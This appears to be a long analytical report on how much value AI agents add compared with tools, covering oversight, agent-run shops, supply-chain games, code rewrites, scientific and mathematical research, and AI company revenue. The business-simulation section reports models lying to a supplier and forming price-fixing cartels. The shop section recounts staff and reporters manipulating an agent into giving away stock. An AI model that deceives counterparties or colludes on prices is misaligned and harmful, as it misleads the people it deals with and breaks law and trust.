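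Whether the person helps depends largely on who is better at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, in the 2024 analysis, the person and the AI together beat the person alone by 0.46 when the person was stronger, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was stronger.

A firm can't always use this result, because it may not know in advance whether the person or the AI is stronger. Picking the better of the two after the experiment also makes the combination look slightly worse than it is, since a lucky result for either one raises the score the combination has to beat.

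Even a less accurate person can help if their errors differ from the AI's. Suppose a model's sales forecasts are typically wrong by 10 units and a manager's by 15, with neither consistently too high or too low. If the shop averages the two forecasts, its typical error is:

*Error of the average = ½ √(10² + 15² + 2 × r × 10 × 15)*

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's errors and the manager's. If the errors are unrelated, *r* is zero and the average is wrong by about 9 units, which is better than the model alone. If *r* is 0.8, the average is wrong by about 12 units, and giving the manager's forecast any weight makes the result worse. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) finds that on a range of real forecasting problems, current models' errors are too similar to people's for combining their forecasts to help reliably. Prompting the models to make different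 errors had little effect.

Dividing a task between a person and an AI may be better than having both judge the same thing. In the 2026 analysis, human-AI combinations did better when each handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this is only a correlation, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

### What expert feedback adds

People can also improve an agent's work by explaining what is wrong with it. Upwork, a freelance marketplace, tested this on 322 simple jobs from its website in *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Expert freelancers graded each agent's work against a list of requirements and wrote comments, and the agent then retried the jobs it had failed.

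| Model | Completed alone | Completed after one round of feedback | Failed jobs rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19% |

Upwork advertised this as an increase in completion rates of "up to 70%". That figure is GPT-5's relative gain, and the absolute gain was 14 percentage points. Upwork earns money when clients hire freelancers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that agents need freelancers' help. Upwork says simple jobs like these make up less than 6% of the value of work on its platform.

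The study also can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of a second try, because no agent retried its failed jobs without feedback. Even if feedback caused all the improvement, experts had to comment on about five of GPT-5's failed jobs to fix one. If each round of feedback and rechecking cost $15, each fixed job would cost about $79, which could be more than a small job is worth.

### Samples, tests and second models

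A firm that can't afford to have people check everything can have them check a sample, as in the earlier refund example. However, the firm will count only the errors that the reviewer notices. If the sample contains five errors and the reviewer catches 60% of them, the firm will count three and underestimate the agent's error rate by 40%. To correct the estimate, the firm needs to know what share of errors the reviewer catches.

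Automatic tests can check every result, but only for problems someone anticipated. If the agent writes both the code and the tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into both.

A second AI model is more flexible, and it is sometimes more thorough than a person. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Several praised the AI for reading the papers' code, which they thought human reviewers wouldn't do. One scientist used Claude Code to check a criticism that another version of Claude had made, which is a weak check if both versions tend to make the same mistakes.

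*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on small programs with one planted bug each. Some bugs broke a rule that the code didn't reveal, such as how an insurer counts the days in a year when it calculates part of a premium. The reviewers caught from none to all of these bugs, depending on the bug and the model, and using models from different companies didn't eliminate the misses. The experiments used only five programs each, so the exact rates mean little.

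A second checker can lose most of its value if it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose each of two models catches 80 of an agent's 100 errors. If their misses are unrelated, both miss only four errors. But if 15 of the errors can be detected only with a rule that neither model has, adding the second model reduces the number of missed errors only from 20 to about 15.

Someone who knows the missing rule can write it into the instructions and tests before the agent starts. This still takes human expertise, but an hour spent writing down how the insurer counts days may save a reviewer from checking the day count in a thousand premiums.

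AI checkers can also be too lenient. The AI judge for the Remote Labor Index, for example, was too lenient with newer models. A firm should therefore compare an AI checker with careful human reviewers on a sample of current work before relying on it.

### Which work should keep its reviewer

Human review is easiest to justify on work that agents usually get wrong, such as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, because even a reviewer who misses a third of the bad results keeps most of them from reaching a client. Review is also worth more when the reviewer has information that the model lacks, such as what the client likes or how the insurer counts days.

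The evidence favours removing the person, or giving them a different part of the job, for some narrow decisions that AI makes more accurately. The MASAI trial, for example, replaced the second radiologist on most breast scans without a marked rise in missed cancers. But much of this evidence concerns single judgements, such as whether a scan is suspicious, so it is a weaker guide to agents that take many steps, where an early mistake can spoil everything that follows.

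The experience of the company that doubled its output suggests that firms can review a smaller share of routine software changes without immediate harm when those changes have good tests. This evidence comes from one company, and some defects may take longer to appear than the study lasted.

None of these studies shows whether people can catch mistakes in an agent's long-term plans. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that experiments on oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks. In such tasks, researchers usually know the right answer and can count the errors people miss, but a board reviewing an agent's plan to enter a new market has no right answer to compare it with.

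## Agents running businesses and managing operations

Running a company is the usual example of valuable work that an AI could do only if it can plan and act. A small shop is a good place to test whether an AI can do this, because the shop's bank balance shows how well its manager is doing. Since 2025, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has put agents in charge of vending machines, a boutique and a café.

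### A shop in an office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first test, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers on Slack, an office messaging service. Staff from Andon Labs restocked the refrigerator and, without telling the agent, acted as its wholesaler.

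The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes at a loss, and for a while it told customers to send money to an account that did not exist. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were almost all of its customers. When one of them questioned this, the agent announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it resumed within days.

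A simple program would have avoided most of these losses. Checkout software can refuse any price below cost, and it always gives the same payment details. The soft drink sale is an exception, because few shops would have a rule for such an offer. A shop might want an agent to take up unexpected opportunities like this, but this agent missed $85 of profit.

The business did much better in its second phase, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). It added machines in New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic had switched to newer models, given the agent a customer database and a web browser, shown it what each item had cost, and let it collect payment before ordering. Because so much changed at once, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better planning. But Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was also one of the simplest,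 which was to make the agent check prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. People added this fixed step because the agent had not reliably taken it by itself.

Anthropic also tried adding a second agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks they shared many blind spots.

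In the second phase, the shopkeeping agent still couldn't pay suppliers, so a person had to check its purchases. The results therefore apply to a partly supervised agent. Neither report compares the agent with an ordinary vending company, which would probably be an office's next best option, so the profits don't show how much value the agent added.

### A year in simulation

Andon Labs also built Vending-Bench, a simulation of the same kind of business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The agent negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it, and deals with delays and daily fees. It starts with $500, and its score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that one run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

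In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 took first place with an average of $11,182. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make about $206 a day for 302 days, or about $62,000. The best agent stayed in business all year but earned about 17% of that.

Some simulated profits also come from conduct that would get a real firm into trouble. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer. In the company's other business simulations, the model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Opus 5 and two rivals also coordinated prices when they ran competing vending machines, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). A real owner would have to subtract expected fines and lost goodwill, which the simulation's final bank balance omits.

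### A boutique and a café

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a boutique in San Francisco called Andon Market. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 to Luna, an agent that runs on Claude. The same month, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm with a $21,000 budget, managed by Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini.

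Both agents set up their shops well. Luna found painters on a review site, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and reviewed their work, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). Firms rarely do this work, and each task takes many small steps whose order depends on other people's replies. Setup is where agentic planning helped these shops most clearly, although nobody has published how many hours it saved.

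The agents did worse at the routine work. Mona ordered too much bread on some days and ordered it too late on others, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves. Other examples in an Andon Labs post, which Willison (2026) links to, include 120 eggs for a café with no stove. An Andon Labs employee blamed the model's limited context window (the amount of text it can process at once), saying the agent forgets having placed an order once that order drops out of the window.

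Neither business has reported a lasting profit. Andon Market was down $62,000 after about four months, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. The café took in $5,700 in its first weeks but spent more than $16,000, some of it on setup. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, the cost of running the model matched or exceeded the café's takings. That kind of cost was tiny compared with an expert's wages on GDPval's tasks, but it can matter a great deal when a business earns this little.

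These losses don't show that a person would have done better. By Luna's estimate, Andon Market has to earn about $500 a day to break even, and half of that goes to rent. Andon Labs chose the premises to run an experiment, and there is no similar shop with a human manager to compare it with. The publicity also distorts the results, because it brings in curious visitors who may never return.

Axel Backlund, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thinks Luna can do each task individually but may lack "a strategic element", according to the Retail Owners Institute. If he is right, Luna falls short in the part of the job where planning should matter most. But better strategy would not have fixed the bread orders, which needed only an accurate record and some arithmetic.

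### Agents against an ordering formula

Shops have long used a simple rule to decide how much to order:

*Order = target stock − stock on hand − stock on the way + customer orders not yet filled*

If a café needs 40 bread rolls, has 12 and is expecting a delivery of 20, it should order 8 more. An agent that doesn't count that delivery will order 28.

The beer game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s, tests how well people manage a supply chain. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Every week, each player decides how much to order from the next business up the chain, and pays for holding unsold beer and for failing to fill orders. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and shipments typically take two weeks. Players who ignore the beer already on its way order too much, and the swings in orders grow larger at each step up the chain.

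Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, gave all four roles to language models and compared the results with those of more than 100 students who played under the same conditions. Without any special help, GPT-5 mini had costs 33% lower than the students', and Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, had costs 77% lower. The best arrangement, which added spending limits and shared information, cut costs by up to 80%.

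The averages conceal large differences between runs, even though customer demand was the same every time:

| Agent | Average cost | Worst of 30 runs | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B, trained on the game | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Asking a model for the same decision 100 times and taking the most common answer did not make its decisions more consistent. Long and colleagues conclude that the models lacked a sound ordering policy, so repetition only reproduced their mistakes. A fixed spending limit cut GPT-5 mini's costs by 25% because it stopped the agent from over-ordering after it ran out of stock. Training on simulated games cut Qwen's costs by 40%, but it also made the general model more like a narrow system for ordering stock.

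Students are a weak baseline because people play this game badly. In experiments that John Sterman published in 1989, human teams' costs were about ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings. An agent that cuts human costs by 80% would still have about twice the costs of Sterman's rule. The comparison is rough, since the two studies had different players and Sterman chose the settings with knowledge of the demand. But it suggests that a simple rule could achieve much of the agents' advantage over people without a language model.

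The formula is also more consistent than the agents. When Long and colleagues held customer demand at four units a week, the agents' orders still varied from run to run, especially near the factory. Once every business has reached its target stock, the formula orders exactly four units each week, because it only replaces the units sold.

Somebody has to adjust the target when conditions change. An agent might read that the school next door is closing for the holidays, lower the target for sandwiches and leave the arithmetic to the formula. UPS divides its work similarly, using software to plan the route and relying on drivers to deal with obstacles such as locked gates.

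### Half a million lines of code in eleven days

Agents have done much better on some large projects with a clear end. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, July 2026) describes how Sumner moved Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. About 50 agent workflows ported 535,496 lines in 11 days while one engineer supervised. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, and he used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5 for much of the work, so this is a company's account of its own product.

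Some outside evidence suggests that the result works. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which indicates that Anthropic had already shipped the new version to users.

The engineer could not have checked this work alone by reading it, because 535,496 lines in 11 days is about 2,000 lines an hour, day and night. Most of the checking had to be done another way, and Bun already had a large set of automatic tests. The new program was also supposed to behave the same way as the old one, so its results could be compared with the old program's. An agent could change some code, run the tests within minutes and try again. Users could keep the old version until the new one was ready.

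A shop manager has few ways to check a decision before spending money on it. Nobody can run a test to find out whether customers will want 30 kinds of candle, and unsold candles cost money even if the manager learns from them.

The tests were not a complete check either. In May, Sumner said that the Rust version passed 99.8% of them, which would leave 20 failures in a set of 10,000. West, in *Bun, Zig, and Rust*, could not verify the 99.8% figure.

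The speed came from the engineer's organisation of the work as well as the agents' planning. Willison describes trial runs and adversarial review, in which reviewers look for faults in the new code. freek.dev's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* calls the project a mechanical rewrite guided by tests, and suggests that the alternative was to pause new features for a year. Compared with that alternative, the agents added a great deal of value. A more rigid workflow using the same model might have captured part of that value, but Sumner's project did not compare the two.

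### Contracts, employees and difficult customers

In the office shop, an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed months earlier. The shopkeeping agent and its chief executive were both ready to agree before another staff member pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The agent also offered someone $10 an hour to guard the refrigerator, although that was below California's minimum wage and the agent had no authority to hire anyone.

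People caught both mistakes, though a reviewer who had never heard of the onion law might have approved the contract too.

At Andon Market, the human staff are legally employees of Andon Labs, whose team handles personnel matters, such as pay when Luna cancels a shift. Luna had approved every request for time off, and the shop had to close when nobody was left to open it. A scheduling program could have prevented this by refusing a request when no one else was available. One employee told the *New York Times*, "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation." Her pay for the time she spends doing this is a cost of checking Luna's work, even if the shop's accounts record it as ordinary wages.

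Customers may also try to cheat an agent. One Anthropic employee convinced the shopkeeping agent, without evidence, that a whole department had voted on a name for its chief executive, and the agent then announced that a colleague had been chosen as chief executive. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls that *Wall Street Journal* reporters who tested the system in their newsroom persuaded it to give away its entire stock. Futurism adds that the agent ordered a PlayStation, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

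Unlike an ordinary vending machine, the agent could be talked into ordering a PlayStation, but it could also find a supplier of Dutch chocolate milk, which it did quickly when a customer asked. To get the benefit of these searches without the unwanted purchases, an owner could let the agent look for products and suppliers, have software enforce prices and reorder stock, and have a person approve contracts and unusual purchases.

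## Agents and tools in scientific research

A biologist who wants to know how a protein works has to choose an experiment, run it, interpret the result and decide what to try next. If the slowest part is a prediction, such as the protein's shape, a tool that makes the prediction can speed up the whole project. Better predictions will help less when repeating these steps is the slowest part, and AI that plans and runs experiments may then add more.

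Anthropic (2026), which sells agents, leans towards the second view. It argued in February that biologists now produce data faster than they can turn it into reliable findings. An Anthropic representative called AlphaFold's achievement "incredible" in Fortune (2026), but said the company's agents were different because they would work with scientists throughout the research process.

### AlphaFold's effect on biology

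AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of building blocks. It doesn't choose which protein to study or decide what to do with the answer. Google DeepMind, which developed it, says that working out one shape by experiment can take several years and hundreds of thousands of dollars, while AlphaFold takes minutes.

A prediction is usually worth much less than the cost of getting the same result by experiment, because nobody would have run most of those experiments. If a drug company would pay at most $2,000 to know a protein's shape, the prediction is worth $2,000 to it, even if the experiment would have cost $200,000.

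*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* provides the best recent estimate of AlphaFold's effect on experimental work. It finds that the rate at which scientists determine protein shapes by experiment has hardly changed since July 2021, when researchers suddenly gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted shapes. The rate should have fallen if predictions had simply replaced experiments, or risen if a lack of predictions had been the main obstacle to experiments.

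Scientists did change how they work after AlphaFold. To turn X-ray measurements into a protein's shape, they usually need a rough model to start from, which is hard to find when the protein is unlike any already solved. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* reports that the chance of using a starting model for these proteins rose by 21 percentage points after AlphaFold. By the end of the study period, more than half of the new structures for such proteins used a model derived from AlphaFold. These models make the calculation easier, but scientists still have to produce the protein, grow crystals of it and take the measurements.

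A more favourable figure comes from the Innovation Growth Lab (2025), which found that researchers who build on AlphaFold 2 submit new experimental structures at a 45% to 49% higher rate. Google DeepMind supported the study, but the Innovation Growth Lab kept full control of it. Google DeepMind (2025) presents the figure as an increase that users "see", but it is an association, and productive laboratories may have adopted AlphaFold sooner.

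Both findings can be true. For example, if AlphaFold's users previously produced a fifth of all experimental structures, a 45% rise in their output would raise the total by 9%, provided everyone else's output stayed the same. If everyone else's output fell by about 11%, the total would not change.

Counting experiments also misses much of AlphaFold's value. According to NBER, only about 8% of the proteins in Swiss-Prot, a large database, had an experimental structure. For many of the rest, researchers now have a prediction where they previously had nothing. The downstream benefits are less clear. The Innovation Growth Lab found only a moderate and mixed effect on patents, clinical articles and disease-related research, and it describes the bottleneck as fitting AI into existing research methods.

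### Proteins that an agent designed

Designing a new protein involves more decisions than predicting the shape of an existing one. In *Claude accelerates protein design*, Anthropic describes asking Claude to design binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. People gave Claude its initial instructions but otherwise had little involvement in the campaign.

Claude produced working binders for 14 of 15 targets, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Two outside laboratories tested the designs, but Anthropic reported the results itself. Across all targets, more than 20% of the designs from two Claude models worked, though the rate for individual targets ranged from 0% to 90%.

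eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that 40% of Claude's designs for one target worked, compared with 3.7% of human entries in an earlier competition. This is weak evidence that the agent beats a good scientist, because competition entrants can vary widely in skill and may have used older design software. A better test would compare Claude with an expert who has the same software and time. Anthropic expects that experts who guided Claude and gave it feedback would get better results than Claude did with little help.

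### Proofs that a computer can check

Agents can check their work quickly in mathematics, as they can in software, because a computer can check a formal proof. A protein, by contrast, has to be made before anyone can test it. Mathematicians increasingly write formal proofs in a language called Lean. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* reports that OpenAI's models produced one major proof on October 18, 2026, and that a Lean version followed the next day.

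In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested AI on 68 open problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The AI had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean without human help. Each model got one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. If it had spent the full $300 on every problem, the run would have cost $20,400, or $10,200 per solution. The score was low partly because Bloom picked the problems from 652 for their difficulty and mathematical interest. By the end of October, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 as solved, but that count includes solutions by people.

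OpenAI gave an unreleased model a much larger set of about 4,000 problems and announced the results on October 6 in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It published 722 manuscripts on 372 of the problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. If so, it fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried.

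The average result used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly value at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, including them raises the cost of each of the 372 results to about $1,100 to $10,800, which is still cheap compared with a mathematician's annual salary.

About 42% of the 372 main results, or roughly 156, came with a Lean proof. Even these proofs could be of the wrong statement. For example, if a conjecture is about all numbers with some property, a mistake in the Lean code could define the property so that no number has it. Any claim about all such numbers would then be trivially true, and Lean would accept a proof of it.

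A milder mismatch occurred with an earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof didn't match its written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution, so the proof may be correct even though the published explanation describes something else.

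Outside mathematicians had checked only a small part of the October release by late November. Their findings, and OpenAI's own corrections, are mixed:

- OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that one contained a sign error and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, and Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports its statement that an internal audit had found the problems.
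- Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).
- Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he is most concerned about the majority without Lean proofs.

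Some papers are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who found the solution to one of his favourite problems unintelligible. If an expert needed a week for each of the remaining 719 manuscripts, reading them would take about 14 working years. Excluding failed attempts, the model could have produced the 372 results one at a time in under seven weeks. Human understanding now limits how quickly mathematicians can use these results, at least where the proofs are right.

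The release is less clear evidence for agents than its size suggests. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Sutherland considers such claims unverified until others can use the model. If OpenAI is right, a mathematician could use the system much like a tool: ask a question, receive a proof and decide what to do with it. The system may still plan its search for the proof, which fits Branwen's argument that choosing what to compute leads to better answers. Planning would then matter a great deal to the result, even though the AI never acts outside the problem.

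Larger projects may need more coordination. For the Navier–Stokes result, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents over 88 hours, according to The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs*.

### What scientists would have found anyway

A correct result adds less value if people already had it or were about to find it. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had found existing papers that Bloom, who maintains the list of problems, didn't know about. This was a useful literature search, which a tool can do.

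Later cases are harder to judge. OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in the summer of 2026, and experts told *Scientific American* that two of the most exciting results used earlier ideas without citing them properly. Two mathematicians working on problems related to Navier–Stokes alleged that OpenAI had used their unpublished ideas, which OpenAI denies.

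Biology has a similar dispute. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The *New York Times* article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Claude saved a month if the group was a month away from the same conclusion, but may have contributed much more if the group was stuck. Deciding who deserves credit therefore affects how much value to attribute to the AI.

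### Research on AI itself

AI research lies between mathematics and biology, because a computer can run the experiments but can't always check whether they answer the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers had not yet been published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing, and the researchers who wrote the papers judged the results.

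The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the original authors rejected both results because the agents had made no substantial progress on the research questions. A likely reason is that engineering gives clearer feedback. An agent can see that a program has crashed and try something else, but an experiment can run perfectly and still be irrelevant to the question. Two papers are a small sample, and researchers who have already found one answer may undervalue a different one. The agents also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has since replaced.

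Agents did much better when researchers gave them a score to improve. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) studied ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in AI models, such as deception and flattery, that existing benchmarks can measure. Agents proposed data and training methods to reduce each one without making the model much less capable. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark they hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

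Those methods beat the ones that 28 experienced researchers had designed. But the researchers had at most eight hours and had to submit one-shot methods, and the study compared their work with the agents' best. If people and agents had equally good ideas on average, and scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 20 ideas would on average score almost 19 points above the mean. The extra benchmark makes it less likely that the agents merely got lucky, but it doesn't remove the advantage of trying many ideas and keeping the best.

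That advantage is still worth having if attempts are cheap. However, a fixed workflow could also generate ideas, test them and keep the best, so the result doesn't show how much the agents' planning added. Starting the agents with people's ideas didn't improve their results, which suggests that expert guidance adds little when a benchmark already defines success.

Many research questions have no such benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that agents could produce convincing safety research with systematic errors that neither they nor human reviewers notice. Faster research could then make people more confident in a wrong conclusion.

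The companies' own figures are more optimistic. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. If the 26% were a share of working time and Claude did that part instantly, the company's research would be at most 1.35 times as fast. The figure measures how much work Claude leads, which is weak evidence of how valuable that work is.

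OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set its priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. These claims are compatible with Kirgis and colleagues' result, because agents can do a lot of engineering for a company while its researchers choose the questions.

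### One project with tools and with an agent

Suppose a small laboratory wants a protein that binds to a target involved in a disease. It has software that predicts protein shapes and proposes designs, and it pays an outside firm to make and test 50 designs, which takes 15 working days. A scientist can run the software and make each decision, or an agent can do most of this work and ask for approval before ordering the tests. The figures below are invented, but they show which steps could still take up a person's time.

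| Step | Scientist's time with tools | Scientist's time with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the target and what the protein must do | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Find out what earlier research established | 12 hours | 1 hour |
| Generate and compare designs | 20 hours | 1 hour |
| Choose 50 designs and approve the order | 6 hours | 2 hours |
| Deal with the testing firm | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Interpret the results and plan the next round | 10 hours | 2 hours |
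| **Total** | **60 hours** | **18 hours** |

The agent saves 70% of the scientist's time, worth $3,360 at $80 an hour. But the laboratory tests take just as long, so the project only shortens from 22.5 working days to about 17, assuming the scientist works eight hours a day and the agent's computing takes negligible time. Anthropic also had Claude interpret two sets of chemical measurements, which took 23 and 19 minutes, but someone had to make the compound and measure it first.

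Better designs could be worth more than the time saved. If each test costs $200 and 5% of designs work, the laboratory can expect to spend $40,000 to get ten successes. If 20% work, it can expect to spend $10,000. But if the scientist could get the same success rate using the same software without the agent, the agent adds only the value of the 42 hours it saves, minus its running cost.

An agent would be more useful if the laboratory could test designs overnight. The scientist's 60 hours would then make up most of the project's time, and the agent could use each result to revise the next design before the scientist had time to read the result. Someone would still have to choose a target worth binding to, and clinical trials would take years to show whether the protein helps patients.

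## What firms and users pay for

Purchases are useful evidence of the value an agent adds. A laboratory that renews its subscription to a research agent has seen how much time the agent saves and how often it goes wrong, which outsiders usually can't observe. A buyer who could have bought a cheaper tool, written a script or hired a person must expect the agent to be worth the extra cost. But buyers can be wrong, and the price they pay is only the minimum they expect to gain.

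### What Anthropic's customers buy

Some of the most detailed figures come from the accounts Anthropic published in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. OpenAI has postponed its own listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* (2026) reports that $13.1 billion of this came from usage fees, which rise with the amount of work a customer gives the models. Fixed subscriptions brought in the rest.

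The split between usage fees and subscriptions does not match the split between income from agents and income from chat. A firm that has Claude translate every letter it receives pays usage fees without using an agent. 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the filing, explains that subscriptions include business plans as well as personal ones. Some people on the business plans use the coding agent Claude Code.

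Spending per user separates the two better. In the third quarter, people on the Enterprise plan who didn't use Claude Code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. The top 5% of Claude Code users cost about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500. Some firms evidently expect a lot from heavy use of agents. But this compares the heaviest Claude Code users with the average person who didn't use it. If the other 95% of Claude Code users cost $75 each, the average for all Claude Code users would be about $146, roughly twice the average for people who didn't use it.

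Anthropic's existing customers have also raised their spending roughly ninefold, an increase that curiosity alone would hardly explain. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that the company's net revenue retention, which measures how existing customers' spending changes, was about 900%. This figure excludes people on personal subscriptions.

Anthropic's revenue growth has since slowed, from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, when the company also returned to an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The loss includes the cost of developing new models, so it doesn't prove that Anthropic sells its current ones below cost. If Anthropic does sell them below cost, customers may buy less once prices rise.

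Some of the revenue is also poor evidence of what agents are worth to ordinary firms. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) says these customers probably include rival AI companies that train their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic also focused on coding early, so its customers may want coding agents more than other AI companies' customers do.

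### What chat is worth to people who pay little for it

A product that earns less can still be worth more to its users. In this invented example, an employer spends 20 times as much on a programmer's agent as on an office worker's chat assistant, but gains slightly less from it:

| | Chat assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved per month | 5 hours at $40 | 20 hours at $80 |
| Value of that time | $200 | $1,600 |
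| Price | $75 | $1,500 |
| **Net gain** | **$125** | **$100** |

Many people pay nothing for chat, so what they gain from it doesn't appear in revenue. Anthropic records the cost of computing for its free users as a sales and marketing expense. Economists can estimate such gains by offering people money to go without a service for a month. If 100 million free users would each need $10 a month to give up chat assistants, chat would be worth $12 billion a year to them. The offer would have to cover every chat assistant, because someone who lost only Claude could switch to ChatGPT and lose very little.

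People often use chat for things that an agent could not improve by acting. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), explanations were the most common result of conversations with Claude, at 17%, ahead of documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. In personal conversations, explanations and recommendations made up almost half. Branwen's argument that people want results instead of advice doesn't apply to someone who wants to understand a medical test, because the explanation is the result they want.

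In work conversations, by contrast, the most common products were documents and reports, at 20%, with email drafts at another 7%. Someone still has to send the email or act on the report, so an agent could save a further step. The figures combine ordinary chat with Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, so they already include some agentic use.

### How much of the work users hand over

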